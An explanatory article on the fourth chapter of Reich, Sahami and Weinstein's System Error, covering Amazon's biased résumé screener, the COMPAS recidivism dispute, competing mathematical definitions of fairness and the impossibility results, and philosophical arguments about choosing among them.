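# Rob Reich, Mehran Sahami and Jeremy Weinstein on algorithmic fairness in System Error

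## The chapter's question and the Amazon hiring tool

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether computer programs treat people fairly when they help decide who gets a job interview, a loan or release on bail. Reich, Sahami and Weinstein (2021) devote the fourth of the eight chapters in *System Error* to it, "Can Algorithmic Decision-Making Ever Be Fair?" All three were Stanford professors when the book came out. Rob Reich is a philosopher, Mehran Sahami is a computer scientist who joined Google when it was a start-up and helped invent email spam filtering, and Jeremy Weinstein is a political scientist who worked in the Obama White House. The book grew out of their undergraduate course, which Stanford News' *Stanford tech ethics course urges students to move responsibly* (2019) describes. Students write code, a policy memo and a philosophy paper, and Reich told Jordan, in *Charting an Ethical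 Course for Technology's Future*, that he knew of no other class that asked for all three. Reich and Sahami taught the course again in January 2026, without Weinstein. Reich and Sahami's lecture slides, in *Ethics, Public Policy, and Technological Change*, cover the chapter's subject in technical detail.

### From optimization to fairness

Chapter 4 opens the second part of the book and builds on an argument from the first. Reich, Sahami and Weinstein argue that engineers learn to see the world as a set of optimization problems, in which they choose a quantity and find the method that makes it as large or as small as possible. The quantity has to be measurable, and what an engineer can measure may differ from what people wanted. Chapter 1 of Perlego's e-book edition of *System Error* gives the example of Soylent, a powdered meal replacement. Its inventor, the engineer Rob Rhinehart, listed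 more than thirty nutrients the body needs, mixed them into a shake and lived on it for a month. The shake worked by the measure he had chosen, but that measure left out taste, company at meals and everything else people eat for. Reich gave a weightier example in *Rebooting the System* (2021), an interview published by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). He said Facebook aimed to connect people, but its main measure of success was the number of people on the platform, which is a poor measure of human connection.

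Programs that judge people present the same difficulty, because someone has to define a good decision in numbers. The titles of the chapter's seven subsections, listed in a library's catalogue record, show the discussion moving from engineering to government. It starts with machine learning and the design of fair programs, goes on to trials, accountability and the part that people play in the decisions, and ends with regulation and a subsection called "Opening the 'Black Box'". A black box is a program whose decisions people can't explain, sometimes including the engineers who wrote it.

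### How a classifier learns

Most of the programs at issue are classifiers, which sort cases into classes, such as "will reoffend" and "will not", using rules learned from past data. *A Very Brief Introduction to Probability and Machine Learning* (Sahami, 2021), a handout for the course, explains one of the simplest, the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt devised in the 1950s.

Each past case has two parts: the inputs, which are facts about a person written as numbers, and a label, which is the outcome on record, 1 or 0. The program keeps one weight for every input. To make a prediction it multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results:

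S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The program predicts 1 if S is above a threshold of zero, and 0 otherwise. All the weights start at zero. The program then goes through the past cases, compares each prediction with the label, and changes the weights only when the two differ. If it predicted 1 and the label is 0, it subtracts each input from that input's weight. If it predicted 0 and the label is 1, it adds each input to that input's weight. It makes many passes through the data (Sahami suggests 2,000) and keeps the weights that produced the fewest mistakes. Sahami's full version also averages the corrections over each pass so that the last few cases don't count for too much.

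In an invented example, a company hired the first of two job applicants and turned down the second. Both can program, so x₁ is 1 for both. Only the second résumé contains the word "women's", so x₂ is 0 for the first applicant and 1 for the second.

- First pass, first applicant: the sum is 0, the prediction is 0 and the label is 1. The weights go from (0, 0) to (1, 0).
- First pass, second applicant: the sum is 1, the prediction is 1 and the label is 0. The weights go to (0, −1).
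- Second pass, first applicant: the sum is 0 again, which is wrong again, and the weights go to (1, −1).

From this point, both predictions match the record and the weights no longer change. The finished classifier adds a point for programming and subtracts one for "women's". Nobody wrote that rule, and gender was never an input.

Reich and Sahami point out that the sum S can serve as a risk score, a number that ranks people by the predicted chance of an outcome. The threshold turns the score into a decision. Wherever the threshold sits, some decisions will be wrong, and they can be wrong in two ways. Suppose that a classifier labels 100 defendants and that a court later learns which of them reoffended:

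| | Reoffended | Did not reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high-risk | 30 | 12 |
| Labelled low-risk | 10 | 48 |

The base rate, the share of the group for whom the predicted outcome occurs, is 40%. Of the 60 people who did not reoffend, 12 were labelled high-risk. These are false positives, and the false positive rate is 20%. Of the 40 who did reoffend, 10 were labelled low-risk. These are false negatives, and the false negative rate is 25%. Raising the threshold for a high-risk label would reduce false positives but increase false negatives.

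Overall accuracy, here 78%, doesn't show any of this. In an extreme case from the slides, 0.5% of a population has some condition, and a classifier that always answers "no" is right 99.5% of the time but misses everyone who has it.

Suppose the 100 defendants come from two racial groups. Race is a protected characteristic, a trait on which the law restricts unequal treatment, so the builders might leave it out of the inputs but still include each defendant's ZIP code. Jonathan Lipman, a student in the 2019 course, told Stanford News that in a racially segregated city, a prediction from ZIP code may in effect be a prediction from race. The ZIP code is then a proxy, a permitted input that correlates with a protected characteristic and can stand in for it.

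### What happened at Amazon

Amazon's résumé-screening tool is one of the failures that Reich and colleagues discuss, according to a review of their book in *Perspectives on Science and Christian Faith*. The facts about the tool come from a Reuters report of October 10, 2018, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relied on five anonymous sources familiar with the project.

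Amazon began the work in 2014, with a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen. The team wanted a program that would rate applicants from one to five stars, much as shoppers rate products. One of Dastin's sources said the hope was to put in 100 résumés, get back the top five, and hire those applicants. The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught each one to recognize some 50,000 terms that had appeared on past candidates' résumés. It trained the models on résumés sent to the company over ten years, most of them from men.

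By 2015 Amazon knew that its ratings of candidates for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two all-women's colleges. They gave little weight to skills that nearly all applicants shared, such as writing code, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

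Engineers edited the programs to make them neutral to the particular terms they had found, but the models could still have sorted candidates in some other discriminatory way. By early 2017 Amazon had disbanded the team. In their summary of the book for the Next Big Idea Club, Reich and colleagues say Amazon scrapped the project because it could not remove all of the bias. Dastin's sources gave a further reason. Because of problems with the underlying data, the models often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and the results were almost random. The case is therefore less clear-cut than the book's summary suggests, since Amazon did not give up an accurate tool for the sake of fairness.

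It is uncertain how much the tool harmed applicants. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the output. This uncertainty matters for the chapter's question. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, the computer scientist Narayanan (2025) argues that the debate over whether algorithms can be made fair is misdirected, since a program's statistical properties are at best loosely related to what happens to people. On that view, judging the tool means considering how recruiters used its star ratings as well as its penalty for the word "women's".

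### Why deleting the gender field would not have helped

Keeping gender out of the inputs would not solve the problem, because the terms that Dastin reports (a club, a college, a choice of verb) were already proxies for it. The two-applicant record above had no gender field, and the penalty still appeared. Deleting proxies one at a time doesn't help much either. Among 50,000 terms, there may be hundreds that are each slightly more common among one sex, and a classifier can combine many weak associations into a strong one. Some of these terms also carry information an employer may properly want. "Executed" may reflect a man's prose style, or it may show that the applicant finished a project. Reich and Sahami say in the slides that it can be hard to determine which of these inputs to allow.

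Fixing an unfair algorithm has to start with finding out whether the unfairness came from the goal, the data or the labels.

Amazon wanted to find good engineers, but no database records who is a good engineer, so the builders had to choose something on record as a substitute. In Reich and colleagues' account of how such a system works, the substitute is whether the company hired the person. Even a perfect predictor of past hiring would find only the kind of people the company used to choose. Reich and Sahami gave their students the same choice in 2026, asking whether a university that wants to admit undergraduates by algorithm should train the model on past admission decisions or on how admitted students later performed. Later performance is closer to what a university presumably wants, but nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done.

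The data can be flawed even when the goal is sound. If most past résumés came from men, a model has few examples of strong female candidates' résumés and may misjudge such candidates for that reason alone. Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, went further in *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*. She wrote that a tool that looks for résumés resembling those it was trained on is "virtually guaranteed" to reproduce the make-up of the existing workforce. She added that few of Amazon's engineers had presumably attended the women's colleges in question.

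Wrong labels are a separate problem that more cases would not fix. If recruiters turned down capable women, those women are recorded as "not hired" when a fair process would have hired them, and training on ten more years of such records would reinforce the error. Criminal justice has the same problem. The slides note that police find more crime where there is more policing, so arrest records partly reflect where officers went.

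It is not clear which of these caused the problem at Amazon. Scarcity alone does not quite explain a penalty. If women had been few among the applicants but hired as often as men with similar résumés, the word "women's" would not have helped predict who got the job, and a well-fitted classifier would have given it a weight near zero. So either the labels disfavored women, or the models scored résumés by their similarity to a mostly male set. Dastin reports that the résumés came mostly from men but does not say what the models used as labels. Gathering more women's résumés might fix the second problem but would not fix the first.

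### The case for using algorithms anyway

Reich, Sahami and Weinstein do not conclude that people should take the decisions back. According to the reviewer in *Perspectives on Science and Christian Faith*, they respond to the proposal that humans keep the last word by noting that part of the appeal of algorithms was to remove human bias, and that returning the humans to power "returns that bias as well". In the 2026 slides, Reich and Sahami go further. They see "enormous potential for good" if algorithms can solve certain problems more accurately and efficiently than people, and they think algorithms might reduce human bias. But they also warn that a program can hide bias behind an appearance of objectivity, amplify it, and give no reasons that a person could contest.

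Amazon's experience supports the warning better than it shows how the tool compared with people. Dastin gives no figures on how many women the recruiters picked with and without the tool, so we can't tell whether it was worse than they were. But a single bad weight in the tool can affect every résumé that comes in, while a prejudiced recruiter affects only some. That difference matters at a company hiring as fast as Amazon, whose workforce more than tripled between June 2015 and the time of the report, to 575,700. However, Amazon's engineers could find the penalty for "women's" and remove it, which no one can do with a recruiter's prejudice.

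## How the definitions of fairness conflict in the COMPAS case

COMPAS, Reich and Sahami's main example in the 2026 slides, is harder than the Amazon case. Amazon's engineers could agree that penalizing the word "women's" was a fault, but the two sides in the COMPAS dispute looked at the same records and disagreed about what a fair result would be.

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a program that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. Northpointe, now called Equivant, developed it. In Broward County, Florida, most people booked into jail answer a questionnaire, and the program turns the answers into risk scores from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The county uses them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The scores are based on more than 100 factors, not including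 race, according to Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*.

In May 2016 the investigative news organization ProPublica reported that the scores were biased against Black defendants. A companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, explains the method. The reporters used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched these people to criminal records by name and date of birth, then checked 400 random cases and found that about 4% of the matches were wrong. They defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, not counting traffic tickets and some municipal violations. To compare error rates, they dropped everyone with less than two years of follow-up, which left 7,214 people, and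 counted both medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending. The table gives their counts for the two largest groups.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled higher-risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Labelled higher-risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Labelled low-risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Labelled low-risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |
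| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |

Precision, the share of people labelled higher-risk who do reoffend, was similar for Black and white defendants, but their error rates differed. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled higher-risk, and white defendants who reoffended were far more likely than Black ones to have been rated low-risk.

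Reich and Sahami give the same percentages in their slides, and these match the counts. The precision figures are easy to mistake for overall accuracy because both the slides and the article describe them as how often the score "correctly predicted" reoffending. Overall accuracy, calculated from the table, is 64% for Black defendants and 67% for white defendants. The slides also say "high-risk" where the reporters included medium scores. If only scores of 8 and above are counted, the false positive rates fall to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, a smaller gap in percentage points but a larger one in proportion.

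Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, reported an error in how the reporters had built their two-year datasets. The exact percentages are therefore open to some doubt, but the conflict between definitions does not depend on them.

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. The company argued that false positive and false negative rates were the wrong measures, and that a label should instead predict equally well for both groups. COMPAS did well by that measure, as the precision figures of 63% and 59% suggest. The two sides also argued about samples, and ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defends using different sets of defendants for different statistical tests. Neither side miscalculated, and *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, a survey by a computer scientist who helped prove one of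 the theorems described below, traces the underlying disagreement to the choice of measure.

### Four definitions

Reich and Sahami teach four definitions of fairness and mention that Narayanan had listed 21 by 2018. The first three, with their formulas, match those in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018). In the formulas, X stands for a person's characteristics and Xₚ for the protected ones. The decision d(X) equals 1 if the person is labeled high-risk, the outcome Y equals 1 if the person reoffends, and s(X) is the risk score. The vertical bar means "given that".

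**Anti-classification** forbids decisions that take protected characteristics into account:

d(x) = d(x′) whenever xᵤ = x′ᵤ

Here xᵤ and x′ᵤ are the unprotected characteristics of two people, who must get the same decision if those characteristics are the same. COMPAS meets this test for race, since two defendants who differ only in race get the same score. The formula does not exclude proxies for protected characteristics, though some researchers want a stronger rule that would.

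**Classification parity** requires equal error rates across groups. For false positives, the formula is:

Pr(d(X) = 1 | Y = 0, Xₚ) = Pr(d(X) = 1 | Y = 0)

One form of classification parity requires that people who will not reoffend have the same chance of being labelled high-risk, whatever their race. COMPAS fails this test because it labelled 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not. Corbett-Davies and Goel use "classification parity" for equality between groups on any measure calculated from the four counts of right and wrong predictions. By that definition, Northpointe's demand for equal precision is also a form of classification parity, and the dispute was partly about which measure should be equal.

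**Calibration** concerns the score before anyone applies a threshold:

Pr(Y = 1 | s(X), Xₚ) = Pr(Y = 1 | s(X))

One definition of fairness requires that, among people with the same score, the same share of each group reoffend. COMPAS nearly meets this definition for race. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants with a score of 7 were arrested again.

Reich, Sahami and Weinstein present Northpointe's reply as an appeal to calibration, but the company's term was "predictive parity", which means that among people who score above a threshold, the same share of each group reoffends. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains why a calibrated score can lack predictive parity. People above the threshold have a range of scores. If one group's high-risk members include a larger proportion of 9s and 10s, a larger share of them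 will reoffend, even though each score corresponds to the same reoffending rate in every group.

**Absence of disparate impact** requires that a policy should not affect groups differently, whatever anyone intended. Reich and Sahami give no formula for it, but a later lecture supplies a test from hiring, the 80% rule in the guidance of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination. The test divides the selection rate of the protected group by that of the reference group, and a result under 80% is a warning of disparate impact. In Reich and Sahami's example, an employer hires 1 of 34 non-white applicants and 10 of 43 white applicants:

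(1/34) ÷ (10/43) = 2.9% ÷ 23.3% ≈ 13%

The employer would have had to hire 7 of the 34 non-white applicants to pass.

Failing the test does not by itself make a practice illegal. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the case that established the doctrine, the US Supreme Court struck down a company's high-school diploma requirement, which had kept most Black employees from promotion. Corbett-Davies and Goel stress that the Court did so because the diploma had little to do with the work. If the company had shown that the job required a diploma, the same disparity would have been lawful.

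On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on employee selection rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still face liability for disparate impact. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind the guidelines' interpretive parts from January 2027.

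The 80% rule was not written for courts, but the same calculation can be applied to COMPAS. If a low-risk label counts as being selected, COMPAS selected 41% of Black defendants and 65% of white defendants. The ratio is 63%, so COMPAS fails the rule. Chouldechova finds it hard to see why the two groups should get high-risk labels in equal proportion when one reoffends more often. She ties disparate impact to error rates instead. Suppose a court gives 12 months to everyone labelled low-risk and 36 months to everyone labelled high-risk. Among people who would not have reoffended, the two groups' average sentences then differ by 24 months multiplied by the difference in their false positive rates. With the COMPAS figures, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about five months longer on average than their white counterparts.

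### Why equal precision forces unequal errors

COMPAS therefore satisfies two of the definitions for race, at least roughly, and violates the other two. An invented example shows why even a better program could not satisfy all four.

In two groups of 1,000 defendants each, 50% of the first and 30% of the second will reoffend. A classifier has 60% precision and a 40% false negative rate in both groups, so it catches 60% of those who will reoffend.

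| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, labelled high-risk | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone labelled high-risk | 500 | 300 |
| False positives | 200 | 120 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The third row follows from the precision. If the 300 reoffenders caught in group A are 60% of everyone labelled high-risk in that group, then 500 people have the label and 200 of them are false positives. Only 500 people in group A will not reoffend, so 40% of them are wrongly labelled. Group B has fewer false positives and more people who will not reoffend, so its false positive rate is lower.

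The same steps work for any numbers. In a group with base rate p, the classifier catches a share p × (1 − FNR) of all members, where FNR is the false negative rate. With precision PPV (for "positive predictive value"), each correct high-risk label comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong labels by the share of people who will not reoffend, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate, in an identity that Chouldechova published:

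FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For group A this is 1 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 40%, and for group B it is 3/7 × 2/3 × 0.6 ≈ 17%. Only the first factor differs, and it depends on the base rate, which a classifier's designer does not control.

The false positive rates can be made equal only by changing the precision or the false negative rate for one of the groups. Group A's false positive rate could be lowered to 17% at the same precision, but the classifier would miss about 74% of group A's reoffenders. Or group B's false positive rate could be raised to 40% with the same false negative rate, but the precision of the high-risk label in group B would drop to 39%, meaning that most people in that group with the label would not reoffend.

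In Broward County the base rates, which count arrests rather than crimes, were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so COMPAS could not have had equal precision, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates for the two groups. The identity does not fix the size of the gap in false positive rates, though. With equal precision and equal false negative rates, those base rates would have made the Black false positive rate about 1.6 times the white one. It was actually 1.9 times, mainly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders, 72% against 52%.

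### The theorem for risk scores

Chouldechova's result concerns labels. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related one for the scores themselves, and this is the theorem that Reich and Sahami cite to their students. It involves three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of, say, 0.3, 30% reoffend. This is slightly stricter than the definition above, because the score has to equal the actual chance.
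- Balance for the negative class: people who will not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who will reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions apply the idea of equal false positive and false negative rates to scores. All three conditions can hold at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

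A few lines of algebra show why. Let x be the average score of those who will not reoffend and y the average score of those who will, each the same in both groups. Calibration makes the average score of a whole group equal to its base rate p, so

(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = p(1 − y + x)

With base rates of 50% and 30%, x must equal both 0.5 times and 0.3 times the same quantity. This is possible only if the quantity is zero, so x = 0 and y = 1. Everyone who will reoffend then has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0, which means the predictions are perfect.

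Neither exception, perfect prediction or equal base rates, helps much in practice. Northpointe's own analysis put COMPAS at about 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Equal base rates make the three conditions compatible, but the example from Kleinberg and colleagues is a program that gives everybody the same score, which would be useless to a judge. Equal base rates also don't ensure equal errors in an ordinary program. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated two groups with the same average risk, one of which had more people at the high end, and a single threshold produced more false positives in that group. Even meeting the three conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

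The theorem applies to any way of assigning risk, so going back to judges' own estimates would not remove the conflict.

Researchers have found partial ways around the conflict. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* describes a scheme in which calibrated scores lead to decisions with equal error rates, provided that the person who receives the scores only applies a threshold to them. Chouldechova's identity implies that the precision of those decisions must then differ between the groups. Other schemes let the program pass some cases to a human, who must still decide them, and meet all the conditions on the rest, for instance by keeping a subset in which the groups' base rates match.

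### Separate thresholds by race

A court that cared most about equal false positive rates could get them without changing the scores by setting a different threshold for each group. In the Broward data, labeling defendants higher-risk at a score of 5 or higher gives a false positive rate of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. Raising the threshold to 8 lowers the Black rate to 16%. Keeping the threshold at 5 for white defendants and setting it between 5 and 8 for Black defendants would therefore bring the two rates close together. This would also raise the Black false negative rate from 28% towards the white rate of 48%, but the same thresholds might not equalize both false positive and false negative rates. Equalizing both exactly may require deciding some cases at random.

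Setting separate thresholds by race violates anti-classification. If a Black defendant and a white defendant have the same age, record and questionnaire answers, COMPAS gives both the same score, such as a 5. Under separate thresholds, only the white defendant gets the higher-risk label, though race is the only difference between them. Reich and Sahami note in the slides that different thresholds by race discriminate on a protected characteristic, while a single threshold can bring back the disparity that the reporters found.

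Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that the conflict arises even when a rule is well designed. They looked for the rule that prevents the most violent crime for a given number of people detained. Without a fairness requirement, the best rule has one threshold for everybody. If false positive rates must be equal, the best rule generally has a separate threshold for each race.

They then estimated the tradeoff using records of 3,377 Broward defendants and their own risk model, which did not use race. A single threshold that detained the riskiest 30% of all defendants would hold 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants among those with no later arrest for a violent crime. Equalizing those two rates while jailing the same number of people would raise violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7%. About 14% of the people detained would be defendants whom the single threshold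 would have released. These figures use arrests to measure crime and cover only immediate effects, so they leave out any longer-term harm from jailing one group more often.

Anti-classification can also conflict with calibration, as the Broward County data on sex show. The county used the same COMPAS scale for men and women. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men, and that a woman's 7 meant about the same risk as a man's 5. A judge who treated men and women with the same score alike would therefore be harsher on women than their risk warranted. The remedy is to let the program take sex into account, as Wisconsin does. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but ProPublica found that Broward County did not use it.

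## Why choosing a definition is a value judgment

A court can't satisfy every definition of fairness at once, and the theorems don't rank the definitions. Reich, Sahami and Weinstein treat the ranking as a question of values, and their argument begins with how a classifier is built.

Someone has to choose the classifier's goal, and the chapter points out that bias can enter with that choice, according to a review in *Strategic Finance*, a magazine for accountants. Programmers who want the classifier to be fair as well as accurate need a formula for fairness, and the candidate formulas almost always conflict. The proof of this conflict gives no reason to prefer equal precision to equal false positive rates, or the reverse. Choosing between them requires judging how bad each kind of error is and who ought to bear it. Castro makes the same point in *Just Machines* about where a classifier should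 draw the line between two classes. The answer depends on how bad it is to jail someone who would have committed no crime, compared with releasing someone who will commit one, and data on past defendants can't settle that comparison.

The answer may also change from one use to another. According to Strategic Finance, the book calls fairness "not easily understood as a timeless and universal thing" and advises designers to consider what it means in a particular social context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of officials using COMPAS to decide which prisoners get helpful services, instead of which ones stay locked up. The program would still produce more false positives among Black prisoners, but a false positive would now mean getting unneeded help, and few people would call that unfair to them.

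### Grading a course

Reich and Sahami introduce the idea to their students using the example of how their own course is graded. The slides list several schemes, including a curve with a fixed number of As, an external standard that everyone could in principle meet, and a grade that takes account of each student's improvement.

Suppose one student scores 88 on the first assignment and 90 on the last, and another goes from 50 to 80. If the teacher grades on a curve with a single A, the first student gets it. If the standard for an A is 80 on the last assignment, both get one. If improvement counts for enough, the second student gets the better grade. Each scheme is a simple algorithm that calculates grades correctly. Choosing among them means deciding whether a grade should reward rank, mastery or progress, and a teacher could defend any of the three.

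Other schemes in the slides are harder to defend. One assigns grades at random, with 50% of students getting an A, 40% a B and 10% a C. This is fair in the sense that every student has the same chance, but the grades would not reflect anyone's work.

### Which likenesses matter

The slides divide fairness into two kinds. Substantive fairness concerns outcomes, and procedural fairness concerns the process that produces them.

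Reich and Sahami use the ultimatum game to show how strongly people feel about outcomes. One player proposes a split of $100, and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. A utilitarian, who judges by the benefit to everyone involved, would see nothing wrong with a split of $90 and $10, since both players end up better off. Someone who thinks people are owed equal treatment would say the split wrongs the second player, even though that player gains $10.

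But equal outcomes can't be the whole of substantive fairness, because treating people as equals sometimes means treating them differently. The slides give school funding and accommodations for students with disabilities as examples. They therefore use Aristotle's principle that fairness means treating likes alike and unlikes unalike. Applying it requires deciding which likenesses between people are morally relevant, which the slides say "is not a question of math!"

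The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that both sides in the COMPAS dispute could appeal to Aristotle's principle that like cases should be treated alike. Equal false positive rates treat two defendants as alike if neither will reoffend, while calibration treats them as alike if the available evidence makes them equally likely to reoffend. The first standard matters to an innocent person who wants to know why the same mistake is made less often with members of another group. The second matters to a judge, who has only the evidence to go on. In other settings people choose to ignore a real difference, as when airports screen everyone's bags although passengers don't all pose the same risk. Many people think this is fairer than singling some out.

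### Rawls and fair procedures

People who can't agree on a fair outcome might still agree on a fair process and accept the result. The slides take this idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished several kinds of procedural justice. In perfect procedural justice, people know independently what result would be fair and have a process sure to reach it. Rawls's example is a cake that one person cuts, knowing that the others will choose their slices first. In pure procedural justice, such as a fair bet, people have no independent test of the result, which is fair because the process was. Rawls put criminal trials between the two, since there is a correct verdict but no process guaranteed to find it. Predicting who will reoffend is like a trial in this way. Choosing a definition of fairness looks more like the pure case, unless moral argument can supply an independent test.

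Rawls used pure procedural justice to find principles for a whole society. As Reich and Sahami explain it, he asked what free and rational people would agree to in an "original position", behind a veil of ignorance. These people don't know their class, race, sex, talents or even their aims in life, so they can't tailor the principles to their own advantage. Rawls argued that they would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the most extensive basic liberties compatible with the same liberties for others. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged, and if positions are open to all under fair equality of opportunity.

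The slides apply Rawls to algorithms only as a set of questions, such as whether to look at outcomes or procedures, and at individuals or groups. The veil of ignorance does exclude some arguments about COMPAS, since nobody behind it could favour a rule because it suited white defendants. But a person who might turn out to be a defendant or a crime victim, of either race, could still favour different rules. Fear of wrongful detention might lead them to choose equal false positive rates or a very high threshold for everybody, while fear of crime might lead them to choose the single threshold that prevents the most violence. Rawls's first principle gives liberty great weight, but it doesn't include a formula for error rates.

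### No formula, or no right answer

The choice of a definition may have a right answer even though mathematics cannot settle it. Mathematics can't settle whether slavery is wrong either, and that question has a right answer. The book's remark about fairness concerns what people agree on, and people disagree about many things that are still true or false.

One fairness rule might be best for bail, and good moral reasoning might identify it. Or several rules might be acceptable and others plainly wrong, as seems true of the grading example. Reich and Sahami write in the slides that there are "multiple reasonable conceptions of fair grading", which implies that some other conceptions are unreasonable. The most sceptical view, that any definition is as good as any other, needs a separate argument, which neither the theorems nor the slides provide.

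### Infra-marginality and the harm of equal error rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel dispute how the choice is framed. They argue that anti-classification, classification parity and calibration are all poor measures of fairness, and that the theorems therefore mainly show conflicts between flawed measures.

Their case against classification parity rests on a statistical problem called infra-marginality. Suppose pupils at two schools take the same exam, with a pass mark of 50. At one school most of those who pass score in the 80s, and at the other most score in the 50s. The average score among those who passed differs widely between the schools, though the examiner held everyone to the same standard. A check for favouritism would compare pupils close to 50, at the margin, to see whether those with equal scores got equal results. An average over everyone who passed includes many pupils far from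 the margin, so it depends on the spread of scores as well as the pass mark.

False positive rates and precision are averages of this kind. If risk is distributed differently in two groups, a single threshold will usually produce different error rates, even if the program estimates every person's risk correctly. In Broward County, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences, so the distributions of risk must differ.

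A group's false positive rate can fall while its treatment gets worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors who start charging people, most of them Black, with minor drug crimes, and courts that release these new defendants as low-risk. Adding 500 such people, none of whom reoffend, to the Black defendants in the ProPublica data would cut that group's false positive rate from 45% to 35% without making anyone better off.

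Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using protected characteristics if they help, and then apply one threshold to all. The threshold comes from costs and benefits. Let r be the chance that a defendant will commit a violent crime if released, b the value of preventing that crime and c the cost of detaining the defendant. Detention prevents rb worth of harm on average, so it is worthwhile when

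r ≥ c/b

If preventing a crime does twice as much good as a detention does harm, the risk threshold for detention is 50%. If it does four times as much good, the threshold is 25%. With 25% as the best threshold, the least harmful way to equalize false positive rates in Broward County would be to use 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white ones. (The 2018 paper prints these two figures in reverse, but they must go in this order because its discussion has white defendants facing the stricter rule.) Both groups would be worse off. A white defendant with a 20% risk would go to jail, although detention would be expected to do more harm than good. A Black defendant with a 28% risk would go free, and since most victims of violent crime know their attacker, the resulting crimes would fall mainly on Black communities.

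Chohlas-Wood, Coots, Goel and a colleague (2023) found the same pattern in medicine. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, they estimated diabetes risk from survey data on 18,000 people and assumed that screening is worthwhile for anyone with a risk above 1.5%. Under that single threshold, screening would miss 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients with it. Making both rates 0.7% would require a threshold of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients. Some white patients would then have tests they didn't need and some Asian patients would go without tests they did need, so it is hard to see whom equal rates would help.

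Calibration has a different weakness. A bank can satisfy it and still discriminate. Suppose Black and white applicants in the same neighbourhood default equally often, but more Black applicants live in neighbourhoods with high default rates. If a bank scores people by neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history, its scores are calibrated, but it can use them to refuse loans to Black applicants who would have repaid. This is close to redlining, the illegal practice of denying credit to whole districts.

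These arguments are strong reasons not to impose any of the definitions as a fixed rule. But the preferred alternative also contains value judgments, since b and c can't be looked up in a court's records. Narayanan cites a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that detention is justified only for people who pose an extremely high risk of serious crime, and that no existing tool can identify them. Corbett-Davies and Goel also accept that detaining Black defendants might cost society more than detaining white ones, which could justify separate thresholds.

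Chohlas-Wood and colleagues imagine a city with 5,000 Black and 5,000 white residents due to appear in court and a budget of $10,000 for rides. Black residents live farther from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. Maximizing appearances would produce 730 extra appearances, with about 30% of the rides going to Black residents. Giving Black residents half the rides would produce 710. The researchers say that no option is the one "correct" choice. When they put a similar problem to 144 Americans, only 19% preferred the option that kept the most people out of jail. The most common choice was to match the population's racial balance, and many people wanted to give Black residents more than half.

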